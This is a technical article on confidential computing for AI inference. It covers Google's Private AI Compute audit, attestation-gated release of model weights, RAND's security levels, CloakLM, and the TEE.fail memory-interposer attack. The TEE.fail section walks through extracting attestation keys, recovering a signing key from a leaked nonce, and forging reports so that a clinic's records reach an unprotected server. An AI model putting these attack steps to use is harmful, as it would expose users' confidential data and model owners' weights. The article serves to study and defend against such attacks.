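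| No complete record of the handshake | Low | Integrity of the connection |
| Fragile checks of Android certificates | Low | Control over who gets in |
| A malicious app can use up a phone's certificate quota | Low | Availability |
| Google and a relay company could cooperate to identify users | Informational | Anonymity |
| Misuse of manufacturers' certificates | Informational | Availability |
| Device checks rely on keys that an owner might extract | Informational | Control over who gets in |
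| Crash tool shows a program's error output | Informational | Confidentiality |

The report's summary describes the denial-of-service problems as low risk overall, but its table rates two of them medium. None of them exposes anyone's data. An attacker could only send messages until a server ran out of memory.

The missing handshake record may be more serious. In many protocols, both sides keep a running hash of every message and compare it, which reveals whether someone altered an early message. The session library, from Google's open-source Project Oak, did not record everything. Anderson and colleagues could not determine whether an attacker could exploit this, and Google was designing a fix.

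The reviewers also noticed a function that checks whether an attestation belongs to the current connection. It checks each successful attestation result and stops if any check fails, so it reports success when there are no successful results. Other code should prevent that situation, so they did not list it as a finding, but two of WhatsApp's flaws also came from software that continued when a check had not happened.

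NCC Group's consultants lacked permission to use Google's internal tools, so they reviewed crash reports by watching a Google employee's shared screen. Google crashed three programs, and none produced a memory dump, but the tool did show developers the programs' error output. Google replied that its logging system keeps only the fixed text of messages written while a program handles user data. An error such as "cannot read: biopsy on Tuesday" would lose its last three words. NCC Group recorded this explanation without testing it.

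### The timing leak in the relay

Cloudflare and Fastly run the relays that hide a phone's network address. As in Apple's service, an issuance server blindly signs a token for each genuine device, so the token cannot link a phone to the request that the inference server later receives.

Timing can link a prompt to the phone that sent it. Someone at Google who could see both servers' records might notice that one phone requested a token at 03:00:00 and that a prompt arrived two seconds later. If no other phone had made contact in between, the prompt came from that phone. The connection takes four steps, and each one narrows the period in which the matching request could have arrived.

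Google replied that the service has so many users that their requests hide one another. This is a good answer for a typical request. If the service has 10 million users and 2,000 phones ask for a token in the relevant few seconds, the insider has 2,000 candidates. The answer is weaker for people with unusual habits. If the text of two requests made on different days showed that they came from the same person, the insider could look for phones present both times. Each unrelated phone in the first group would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of appearing in the second, so on average fewer than one would appear in both by chance.

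Anderson and colleagues mention similar patterns, such as a user who regularly uploads large documents or always sends two requests together. They saw no way to use the method against an arbitrary person, but they call timing the most prominent privacy risk in the system because a lone insider might be able to exploit it and would probably not get caught. They understood that Google was working on a mitigation.

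Observers outside Google can also see the length of encrypted messages, which Google, like Meta, does not hide. The timing of a request can suggest its subject, for example when a user asks for a summary just after a phone call.

As with Apple's and Meta's relays, the protection also fails if the two companies share their records. Anderson and colleagues think this would most likely happen through a court order.

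### One company at every root

The review concludes that user data could reach outsiders only if Google decided to expose it "as a whole organization". For instance, Borg Prime could issue a false token to a front-end server that copied every prompt. This would be hard for one dishonest employee to arrange because separate teams' procedures govern Borg Prime, Keystore and the TPU hardware. If this happened, only the relay would hinder an attack on a particular person.

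Anderson and colleagues consider this power unavoidable because whoever designs the chip that processes the plaintext could build in a way to copy it, and the cryptographic alternatives are far too slow. They also say they know of no commercially reasonable protection that Google left out.

That argument holds for the chip, but it doesn't justify having the chip's designer also run the service and check the evidence. WhatsApp's users rely on AMD and Nvidia for the hardware, so Meta would need a flaw in one of those companies' products, or a stolen key, to fake the evidence. Apple has since required two independent roots of trust for sensitive software when its service runs in Google's data centres. Google could at least let phones check AMD's signatures for the CPU nodes. Apple also designed the chips, ran the service and checked the evidence for its original servers, but it lets outsiders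 examine the programs those servers run.

As with Apple, the concentration of trust in Google matters little to most owners of Google's phones, who already rely on the company for the operating system. It matters more to people who worry that a government might compel Google to act, or that an intruder might get deep into its internal systems.

### What an outsider could check

According to Miller, an auditor of private inference needs to compare public source code, published fingerprints of the programs built from it, logs of what ran, and a certificate signed by the hardware. Of these, Google offered the fingerprints at launch, entering a hash of each server program in a public ledger before the program handled any traffic. Pixel owners could also see in their network log when the phone had used the service.

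| | Google, at launch | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of server programs | Public | Public |
| The programs themselves | Open to auditors whom Google admits | Public within 90 days |
| Server source code | Not published, apart from the Project Oak components | Published for several components |
| Reproducible builds | No public way to check | No |
| Tools for outside researchers | Planned | Virtual research environment |

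Hashes alone do not show an outsider what a new version does. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that Google had published a summary of the audit instead of source code. Anderson and colleagues found that only Google and auditors it gave internal access could verify whether someone had compromised a component.

Even with that access, the procedure had gaps. Its instructions did not explain how to check that the keys used to approve programs were genuine, so a program approved with an attacker's key would have passed. It was also unclear whether the log covered configuration files that could affect security, the same kind of omission that let an insider add code to WhatsApp's servers. A smaller fault was that the procedure computed an approval key's identifier by joining three names with spaces and hashing the result, so the names "david", "alice bob" and "charlie" produced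 the same hash as "david", "alice" and "bob charlie". Google said the procedure was still in development.

### Memory and confidential TPUs in 2026

Private AI Compute originally erased everything when a task ended. In September 2026 Google announced that it would add lasting memory, which Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) presents as a way to bring on-device privacy to memory in the cloud. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) describes a design in which each user gets an encrypted database and only the user's devices hold the keys. When the model needs the data, the device opens an encrypted channel to an enclave, which decrypts the data, answers the request, saves anything new and encrypts the database again.

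Someone who copied the stored databases would get only ciphertext, but an attacker inside the enclave during a session could reach months of accumulated context, whereas before they could reach only the current request. The design also makes it harder to keep a person's requests from being linked. In the version that NCC Group reviewed, the servers could not tell whether two requests came from the same person. Now a server has to find the right person's database each time, so Google needs some way to keep these lookups from linking that person's visits.

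With the announcement, Google published an updated technical brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software, and the results of a new independent audit. Devices will be able to check that the software is genuine before they send personal data. This addresses part of the 2025 criticism, and will address more if outsiders can obtain and study the programs listed in the record.

Google has also started using another company's root of trust with its TPUs. In November 2026 it introduced the TPU 8tx, which pairs Google's accelerators with AMD processors. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes it as a system for "secure and confidential inference". AMD says the system verifies an accelerator's identity and security settings before letting it read protected memory directly. Prompts and weights stay encrypted in the CPU's memory and on the way to the TPU, and hardware isolation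 protects them during the computation. Nvidia's confidential GPUs work similarly, but Nvidia's driver did not yet use direct access to protected memory.

AMD and Google both call it the first cloud TPU with hardware-enforced confidential computing. This seems inconsistent with Google's 2025 description of its hardened platform as comparable to a TEE. The claim may refer only to TPUs that customers can rent, but it could also mean that the older platform relied more on controlling the host's software than on shutting the host out. The announcements are aimed at cloud customers and do not mention Private AI Compute.

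Google did not use its own Axion processor as the host for the new system. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests this is because Google's audited confidential computing products run only on AMD and Intel chips. The article also notes that Google has not published key security details of the TPU 8tx, and that its documentation still told customers they could not attach a TPU to a confidential virtual machine.

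## Keeping model weights secret from the operator of the machine

Apple, Meta and Google built their services to protect users from the company that runs the model. The same hardware can also protect a model's owner from whoever runs the computer. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) put the reported cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million, and the cost of running a stolen model of that kind, which is all a thief would pay, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, so a thief could also remove them and distribute an unrestricted version.

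The reference design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in June 2025 treats keeping the weights secret and keeping the user's data secret as separate goals, and a provider can pursue either one alone. The model's owner may want to keep the weights from a cloud company, a smaller provider with machines closer to the users, or a customer who runs the model in its own building.

### From the owner's disk to protected memory

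The design has three parts. In the build environment, developers write and compile the program that will run inside the TEE. In model provisioning, the owner encrypts the model. The inference service, on the operator's machine, decrypts the model inside the TEE and answers requests.

The protected program is only a loader. It must not contain the owner's secrets, because the operator can read and reverse-engineer the program file. The model's architecture therefore arrives encrypted along with the weights. One loader can serve many models and rarely needs to change, which helps because every change produces a new measurement that someone has to approve.

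The model's owner has to check that the loader cannot leak the weights, and the operator has to check that it cannot leak customers' prompts, so both need its source code. If either one compiles it alone, the other cannot be sure that the compiled program matches the source. A reproducible build solves this. Without one, reviewers can use tools such as BinDiff to analyse the compiled program. The build tools need checking too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that developers were downloading tools for building SGX enclaves over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

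Suppose an owner wants to run a model of one terabyte on a rented server:

1. The owner encrypts the model with a random 32-byte data key. A key management service (KMS), which uses keys on request but never reveals them, encrypts the data key with a second key.
2. The owner copies the encrypted model and the encrypted data key to the operator's storage.
3. The operator starts the TEE and relays its messages, since the TEE has no other connection to the outside.
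4. The loader creates a temporary key pair and gets an attestation that includes the public key.
5. The loader opens a TLS connection to the KMS and sends the attestation and the encrypted data key.
6. The KMS checks the signature and the measurement. If both are correct, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and returns it.
7. The loader recovers the data key and decrypts the model in protected memory.

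In attestation-gated key release, the operator stores the full terabyte of weights only as ciphertext. If the operator changes the loader to write the weights to disk, the loader's measurement changes and the key management service (KMS) does not release the decryption key.

The operator can still keep the ciphertext indefinitely. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of attackers who steal encrypted weights and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the cipher.

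### Where the key service runs

The most convenient KMS is the cloud company's own, which may already support rules that release keys only to an attested TEE. However, an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit the rule and decrypt the stored weights without attacking the TEE. The cloud company could also bypass the rule, so its KMS is unsuitable if the company is the operator the owner distrusts.

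A KMS on the owner's machine avoids both problems, but the owner then has to secure a connection across the internet and write code that verifies attestations correctly. The WhatsApp audits showed that this code is easy to get wrong.

The owner can also run the KMS inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Some confidential virtual machines have no permanent protected storage, so a restart would erase the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a TEE that stays running and holds the key in its encrypted memory, though they note that this complicates the engineering.

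One recommendation is to log every decryption, wherever the key management service (KMS) runs. For especially risky models, the owner can keep the service offline and connect it only when a server has to load the weights.

### Connecting the accelerator

The model also has to reach a GPU or similar chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two approaches, native support in the accelerator and a bridge from a TEE on the CPU. Native support comes in two versions:

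| Approach | Where the weights are in plaintext | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Native, with the key only in the accelerator | The accelerator | Flaws in the accelerator's own protection |
| Native, with a TEE on the CPU as well | The CPU's TEE and the accelerator | Also flaws in the CPU's TEE and the software in it |
| Bridge from the CPU's TEE | The CPU's TEE, the connection and the accelerator | Also the traffic between the two chips |

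If only the accelerator has the key, the software on the CPU just passes along ciphertext and does not need a TEE. Nvidia's H100 instead relies on a TEE on the CPU as well.

In a bridge, the CPU or the hypervisor allows only the TEE to use the accelerator, but data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. Someone with a snooping device on the PCIe link could record the weights, as in the Hermes attack. The accelerator still needs its own isolation, with debugging turned off. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that this approach is not completely secure.

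The design covers a single accelerator and leaves out the links between accelerators. This is a large omission for the biggest models, which have to be spread across many GPUs.

### Flaws in the components and flaws in the design

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into systemic ones, which come with the components, and introduced ones, which the system's builders create.

A stolen attestation key is a systemic risk. If an attacker extracts the signing key from a genuine processor, as TEE.fail demonstrated, they can sign a report that contains the approved measurement and send it from an unprotected computer. The KMS would accept the report and return the data key. The builders cannot repair the chip themselves, so they can only follow security news and install the manufacturer's patches quickly. For the most sensitive models, RAND recommends a team that searches for undiscovered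 flaws in the components.

An old loader that still has permission to decrypt introduces a risk. Suppose version 1 has a bug that lets a specially made input run code inside the TEE. The owner releases version 2 but forgets to remove version 1's measurement from the KMS's list. The operator starts version 1, its attestation is genuine, and the KMS sends the key. The operator then uses the bug to copy the weights. Attestation and the KMS both worked as designed, but deleting version 1's entry from the list would have prevented the theft. Audits and simulated attacks can find such mistakes. WhatsApp had a similar flaw because the app ignored the date when a version was approved.

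### RAND's security levels

RAND defined five levels of security for weights, based on interviews with about 30 experts:

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

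Confidential computing enters at SL4. RAND assumes that attackers at this level know of many software flaws that nobody has made public, so the owner can no longer rely on the operating system to protect weights in memory. The critical protections have to be in hardware. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although RAND judged in 2024 that it was not ready for production. The report adds three conditions, and today's products do not meet all of them:

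| RAND's condition | Today's products |
|---|---|
| The TEE resists physical attacks | Not met, because manufacturers exclude such attacks from their threat models |
| A key generated inside the TEE, and stored only there, encrypts the weights | Possible, but the usual arrangement keeps the key in an outside service |
| Only specified, audited and signed code runs, and it outputs nothing except the model's answers | Partly met, because attestation identifies the code but cannot show that it is free of leaks |

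Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the second condition effectively requires a KMS inside the TEE. The cloud company's KMS, the easiest choice, therefore does not qualify for SL4.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what accelerators would need for the highest security level. This draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It finds that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs fall short because they rely on a TEE on the CPU to control memory isolation and check the code. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to do both itself, so that a compromised host cannot interfere. They also want it to detect tampering wherever data is in plaintext, including the compute cores, and perhaps to erase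 that data in response.

Signing each piece of code is not enough either, because a malicious host can combine operations that are harmless alone to leak the weights. Suppose one approved operation copies a matrix between parts of GPU memory, and another sends the contents of an output buffer to the CPU. The host can use the first to copy a matrix of weights into the output buffer and the second to send it out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current products cannot prevent it. One remedy is for the accelerator's firmware to accept only approved sequences of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the CPU from the trusted computing base. The other is to combine the whole workload into a few large programs and check that they cannot leak anything, separately or together.

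RAND also proposes a limit on output that works even if every other protection fails. At SL4, the hardware would cap the data leaving the protected machines at a fraction of the model's size, for example 5% a year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second. At four bytes per token, all the machines together could send out about 400 tokens a second. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, a single B200 running a small model produced more than 11,000 tokens a second. The cap is therefore much easier to apply to a company's internal research than to a popular chat service. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits were worthwhile. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning before its answers leave the protected area, which would use less of the allowance.

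RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and recommended developing special hardware that would hold the weights and perform only a few permitted operations. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still described such hardware as something that could allow AI use where TEEs are not secure enough. The task force hopes to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. In the undated talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4.

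### When the customer runs the machine

A hospital or government department may have to keep its data in its own building. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that such organisations have often had to build their own models or use open-source ones. If one of them wants a proprietary model, the model's owner has to send the weights to a customer who has administrator rights on the server and can open its case.

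Many companies run software in containers, packages that hold a program and the files it needs. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, groups them into pods and distributes the pods across machines. Ordinary containers share the host's operating system kernel, so the host's administrator can read their memory. Confidential Containers, an open-source project, puts each pod in a small confidential virtual machine with a minimal operating system. The virtual machine downloads and unpacks the program inside protected memory, and a key broker releases the model's decryption key after checking the attestation. Nvidia's version adds a Hopper or Blackwell GPU in confidential mode. Customers do not have to rewrite their applications.

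Nvidia notes that this arrangement has the usual limits of a TEE, such as vulnerability to bugs in the application, and that applications have to protect their own network connections and storage.

A key broker must also identify exactly which program is requesting the key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in the company's own version of Kubernetes, where one confidential virtual machine holds a whole node, a machine that runs many pods. The attestation covers only the software present at launch, and the pods start later, so pods running different programs on the same node have the same attestation. If the broker checked nothing else, a customer's developer could start a pod that fetched the key and saved the weights.

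Confidential AI therefore ties the key to the program's hash and its start-up settings. The settings matter because someone could start an approved program with an option that makes it write its memory to a file. The company cannot rely on Kubernetes to identify pods, because the customer controls the central Kubernetes software and could make it return false information.

Google's Gemini is the most prominent proprietary model that customers can run on their own premises with this kind of protection. In 2025 Nvidia announced that Gemini would run on Blackwell GPUs through Google Distributed Cloud, which places Google-managed equipment in customers' data centres, including ones with no internet connection. According to a later Nvidia post, Gemini was in preview on Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra by 2026. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* names the PowerEdge XE9780 as the server for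 this deployment. The companies mostly advertise protecting customers' prompts and fine-tuning data, but The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* reports that confidential computing also protects the model from unauthorised access.

A site without an internet connection cannot contact a key service at Google, so some way of releasing the key would also have to be on the customer's premises. The customer can also take as long as it likes to attack the hardware physically. Confidential computing can therefore stop a customer's curious administrator from copying the weights, but a determined customer with a laboratory is much harder to stop. A contract and the threat of a lawsuit probably provide much of the protection.

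Confidential computing can also let an outsider test a secret model. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a pilot by the non-profit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The aim was to let the institute run confidential test questions on a confidential model without either side seeing the other's material. The pilot used an H100 on Microsoft Azure, with the public model GPT-2 in place of a secret one and five sample questions. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to move the files and compute. The person who wrote the test could see the model's architecture, so the method did not yet hide everything that an AI company wants to protect.

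### Scrambling the weights instead

CloakLM, by Jain and colleagues, attempts to protect weights on GPUs that lack a confidential mode. It leaves the weights unencrypted but scatters them so that an attacker who copies the GPU's memory cannot easily reassemble them.

Thieves rely on serving software storing weights in a regular order, so CloakLM loads the layers in a random order and then scatters the 2 MB pages that hold them across the GPU's physical memory. The GPU uses a table to convert the program's addresses into physical locations, so the model runs as before. CloakLM also fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

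Jain and colleagues copied the GPU's memory while it ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They assumed that the thief knew the architecture and one correct answer, and tried different arrangements of the pieces until the model produced that answer. They rebuilt up to 11 GB of the model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 MB in the same time with it. A 64 MB piece fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

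They also simulated the Hermes attack by recording data transfers in software, without a physical snooping device. The reconstructed model was a small two-category classifier, and loading the layers in random order cut its accuracy from about 90% to 50%, the level of random guessing. The extra traffic raised the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which is little help when the weights stay in memory for days.

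CloakLM did not measurably slow inference, but it added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per billion weights. Moving the pages again while the model runs, to guard against an attacker who keeps watching, takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU each time. Jain and colleagues found that performance stayed stable when they did this once every 1,500 steps.

The evidence for its security is weaker. Each 2 MB page still holds about a million readable weights at two bytes each, and the experiment tested a thief who tries whole arrangements of pages, not one who looks for patterns within individual pages. If the owner had fine-tuned a public model, a thief could probably match many pages to the public version and learn where they belong. Jain and colleagues aim to make reconstruction cost as much as training an equivalent model, and do not claim secrecy.

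CloakLM and confidential computing have nearly opposite threat models. CloakLM trusts the operating system, hypervisor and drivers of the machine that runs the model, and defends against other machines, other GPUs and people with physical access. It therefore gives no protection on a customer's premises, where the customer controls the host and can read the table of page locations. Confidential computing keeps the host out but leaves the weights in plaintext in the GPU's memory. Jain and colleagues suggest using both, so that someone who read that memory directly would still have to reassemble the pages.

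### Routes that avoid the TEE

Attackers may still get the weights in other ways when the inference server is protected. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

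An attacker with only an ordinary account can train a copy of the model on its answers. RAND recommends limiting how many queries each account can make, watching for suspicious patterns across accounts, and adding a little noise to the probabilities that some services return with each token. It considers these measures less reliable than most of its other recommendations. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets to protect, partly because competitors can train on them.

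Another way to get the weights is to steal a copy that was never in a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave backups outside the scope of their design, and note that an insecure backup could defeat the design's protections. Researchers also need the weights to fine-tune the model and study how it works. At SL3, RAND would let no more than 20 people make copies and no more than 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network.

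Most companies train outside a TEE, so the model usually exists in plaintext before the owner encrypts it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either deleting the plaintext as soon as the encrypted version is ready or training inside a TEE from the start. Deletion doesn't slow training, but it leaves the weights exposed throughout. Training in a TEE protects them during that period but makes each step slower.

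## How the TEE.fail attack forges proof of protection

A hospital's client program, or a key service that guards model weights, releases its secrets when it receives a report signed by a genuine chip. On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix (The Hacker News, 2025) published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the signing keys from Intel server processors. Anyone who holds such a key can produce valid reports without a protected machine.

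In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report that the attacker needs physical access to a server, control of its operating system and less than $1,000 of equipment, which hobbyists can buy secondhand. Confidential computing is supposed to withstand a hostile operating system, so only the physical access is outside what the chips are designed to resist. Earlier work had put the equipment at about $170,000, and operators of blockchain networks had cited that cost as a reason not to worry.

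The researchers placed a small device between a memory module and its slot and recorded the traffic to main memory. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that one version fits in a briefcase, that the attack takes three minutes, and that the attacker never has to connect the device again. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the attack at about 15 minutes.

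The processor encrypts everything it writes to main memory, so the device reads only ciphertext. The researchers still recovered keys from machines with all of Intel's updates installed.

### What the ciphertext gives away

Intel and AMD server chips encrypt memory deterministically. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the data, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program stores a patient's test result at one address as "positive" or "negative". An observer without the key sees one of two ciphertexts there. Once the observer learns which result one of them stands for, they can read every later result at that address. Intel (2026) calls this a codebook and explains that an observer can build a separate dictionary for each 16-byte block.

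Dictionaries work best when a block has only a few possible values. At four bytes per token ID, a block of a prompt holds four tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ combinations. The demonstrations recovered keys rather than prompts.

Keys leak because of how programs sign messages. For each signature, the program picks a new secret number and works through it a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to select an entry from a public table. The observer records the ciphertext of every entry as the program fills the table, then learns the bits by seeing which ciphertext appears again.

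An attacker who learns the secret number used in one signature can compute the private key, because the equation s × k = h + r × d links the two. Here k is the secret number, d is the private key, h is a hash of the message, and r and s are the published signature. All arithmetic wraps around at a large prime. For example, suppose the prime is 23, h = 10, r = 3 and s = 2. If the attacker learns that k = 4, the equation becomes 8 = 10 + 3d. So 3d = −2, which is 21 modulo 23, and d = 7.

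Server memory encryption also doesn't check that data is current, so if an attacker who can write to memory restores old ciphertext, the processor decrypts it as if it were new. Goodin describes TEE.fail as using such replays, but Intel and the researchers describe an attack that only reads memory traffic.

A counter that changes with every write would fix both problems, because equal data would encrypt differently each time and the processor could recognise old data. Intel's first SGX chips, made for PCs, protected at most a few hundred megabytes this way. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped the counter to protect up to a terabyte on servers.

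### From one stolen key to any report

Intel certifies a key for each processor. That key signs a second key, which signs the attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the certified key, so they could create their own report-signing keys and use any computer to forge reports containing any measurement. The certified key came from a machine that Intel rated "UpToDate", its highest status, so a client that insists on the latest patches would still accept the forged reports.

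An inference service also has to show that its GPU is genuine. Nvidia's report does not identify the virtual machine that the GPU serves. Normally this does little harm, because approved software inside the virtual machine checks the GPU, and the processor's report covers that software. According to Intel's documentation, trust in a protected GPU relies on the processor's TEE. An attacker who forges the processor's report can therefore present a report from a genuine GPU in a different computer. A fresh challenge doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can forward it to that GPU, which will sign any challenge it receives.

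The researchers did not extract Nvidia's keys or read protected GPU memory, and they say that they did not even own a GPU.

### A service that passes every check

Suppose a clinic uses an inference service that advertises TDX and an H100, and the operator has a stolen Intel key:

1. The clinic's program sends a random challenge.
2. The operator's ordinary server makes a key pair. It then forges a TDX report that contains the challenge, the public key and the measurement of the approved software.
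3. The operator forwards the GPU's challenge to a rented H100 in confidential mode and returns its answer.
4. The clinic's program finds valid signatures, current firmware, a measurement that appears in the transparency log and a genuine GPU.
5. The program encrypts the patient records to the operator's key. The operator decrypts them, runs the model on an unprotected GPU and keeps a copy.

The operator could also run a cheaper model than the one the clinic paid for. The log doesn't protect against the forgery, because it lists approved programs and the forged report names one of them.

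Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with dstack, Phala's toolkit for running applications in TDX machines. A notebook server and a language model front end both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without a TEE. Goodin reports that the researchers attacked copies of the affected systems, not the live ones.

### Reading one machine's memory

The forgery works with a key from any suitable processor, including one the attacker bought. An attacker can also use the same equipment to steal secrets from a particular server, but this requires physical access to that server and exposes only what those secrets unlock.

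Those secrets can still be valuable. Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of about $57 million, stores the same master key in every node's enclave. Chuang and colleagues extracted one node's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without using Intel's attestation keys.

The researchers also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips. These chips have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but does not stop a device attached to the memory itself. On AMD, the researchers extracted a program's keys but not the key that signs attestation reports. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that an attacker can extract the attestation key from Intel's SGX and TDX because they keep it in main memory.

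Meta told Goodin that WhatsApp's extra protections would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but it did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD chips. When Trail of Bits reported on WhatsApp two months earlier, Meta had left cryptographic proof of a server's identity to a later version.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

The Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers had published WireTap, an earlier version of their attack, a month before. A separate group in Belgium and Britain published Battering RAM at about the same time. Both attacks targeted servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before DDR5.

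| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Georgia Tech, Purdue | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue, Synkhronix |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Method | Listens to memory traffic | Makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory | Listens to memory traffic |
| Result on Intel chips | SGX attestation key | Reading and writing of SGX memory | SGX and TDX attestation keys |

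WireTap took under 45 minutes, and the researchers used it to join Secret Network's test network with a forged report. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the DDR4 attacks affected only its third-generation Xeon processors, while the TEE.fail attack also affects the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6. These newer chips matter more for inference because they run TDX, which Nvidia's confidential GPUs rely on.

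On fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 chips, operators can switch on a mode that stores a short check code with each piece of memory. Intel recommends this mode against attacks that tamper with memory, such as Battering RAM, but it doesn't stop a device that only reads the data travelling to and from memory.

### Outside the threat model

Intel said TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. It had already declined to give WireTap and Battering RAM entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation because it also considers these attacks out of scope. AMD told Goodin that SEV-SNP can help against someone who copies the memory of a switched-off server, but not against a device attached while the server runs.

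Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, according to Goodin. It replied that physical controls, together with "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", reduce the risk to GPUs. This is weak reassurance, because the researchers forged TDX's evidence.

Intel's position matches its published table of protections, which lists partial confidentiality and no replay protection against physical attackers. Companies have been less careful in their marketing. Goodin quotes Nvidia claiming protection from "anyone with physical access to the servers", and lists similar statements by Meta, Anthropic and the maker of the messaging app Signal. Goodin adds that Microsoft's marketing describes the protections without mentioning that they exclude physical attacks. The security researcher HD Moore told Goodin it was surprising to exclude physical access "when it's the entire point".

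How much the exclusion matters depends on who has the server.

Large cloud providers guard their servers closely. According to the Ritual employee's essay, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and Amazon's and Microsoft's are comparable. An intruder would have to bring equipment in, install it on a running server and leave unnoticed. Most customers can reasonably rely on these protections, although a government might order the company to attack its own machines. But the protections cover only servers inside the building, and a forger can use a server anywhere. According to the essay, TDX reports from Google Cloud carried no Google signature. Google also publishes its firmware, so anyone could run it on their own TDX server and produce a report that looked the same. Microsoft's Azure does add its own signature, but above a layer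 of Microsoft software that customers cannot check against its source code.

Smaller hosts such as OVH and OpenMetal rent out whole TDX servers. The essay found that neither company signed a statement about where its machines were, so a customer could not tell their reports from those of a server in a garage. Even if the server is where the host says it is, one employee with an administrator password and a key to the server room has the access the attack requires. Because the chip makers exclude physical attacks from their protections, the customer has to rely on the host's locks and staff, which the customer has probably never seen.

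If a customer owns the machine and only wants to keep its own prompts from outsiders, the exclusion of physical attacks matters little, because the customer controls the building. If the machine holds someone else's model weights, the customer is the potential attacker, and the equipment for the attack costs less than $1,000. TDX then gives the model's owner very little protection against a determined customer.

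### What can be fixed

Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing chips with an update. As of 2026, Sakurai does not think waiting for new hardware is realistic, since the PC version of SGX resisted these attacks but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Intel told Goodin that full protection would make servers significantly more expensive to run.

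Software can protect small secrets by changing the plaintext on every write. The researchers suggest storing a 64-bit counter with a random starting value beside every 64 bits of data. This doubles the memory needed, which is acceptable for a signing key but not for a whole application. Intel adds that a random value that never changes helps little, because it only makes the dictionary larger.

Most practical fixes instead check whose machine produced the report. Every Intel, AMD and Arm processor of this kind has a unique identifier, which Sakurai calls the Chip ID. Suppose a cloud company signs a certificate for chip 8841 in its data centre, and an attacker extracts a key from chip 2207 at home. Intel's certificate for the stolen key contains the number 2207, and the attacker cannot change that number without Intel's signature. The client looks for the cloud company's signature on 2207,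 finds none and closes the connection.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VLEK | AMD, for cloud companies registered with it | Available, AMD only |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Shipped with Intel's attestation software, Intel only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a separate security chip or a virtual version of one | Research design |
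| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations that inspect machines and vote | Early, relying on human witnesses |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Prototype for Intel, AMD and Arm |

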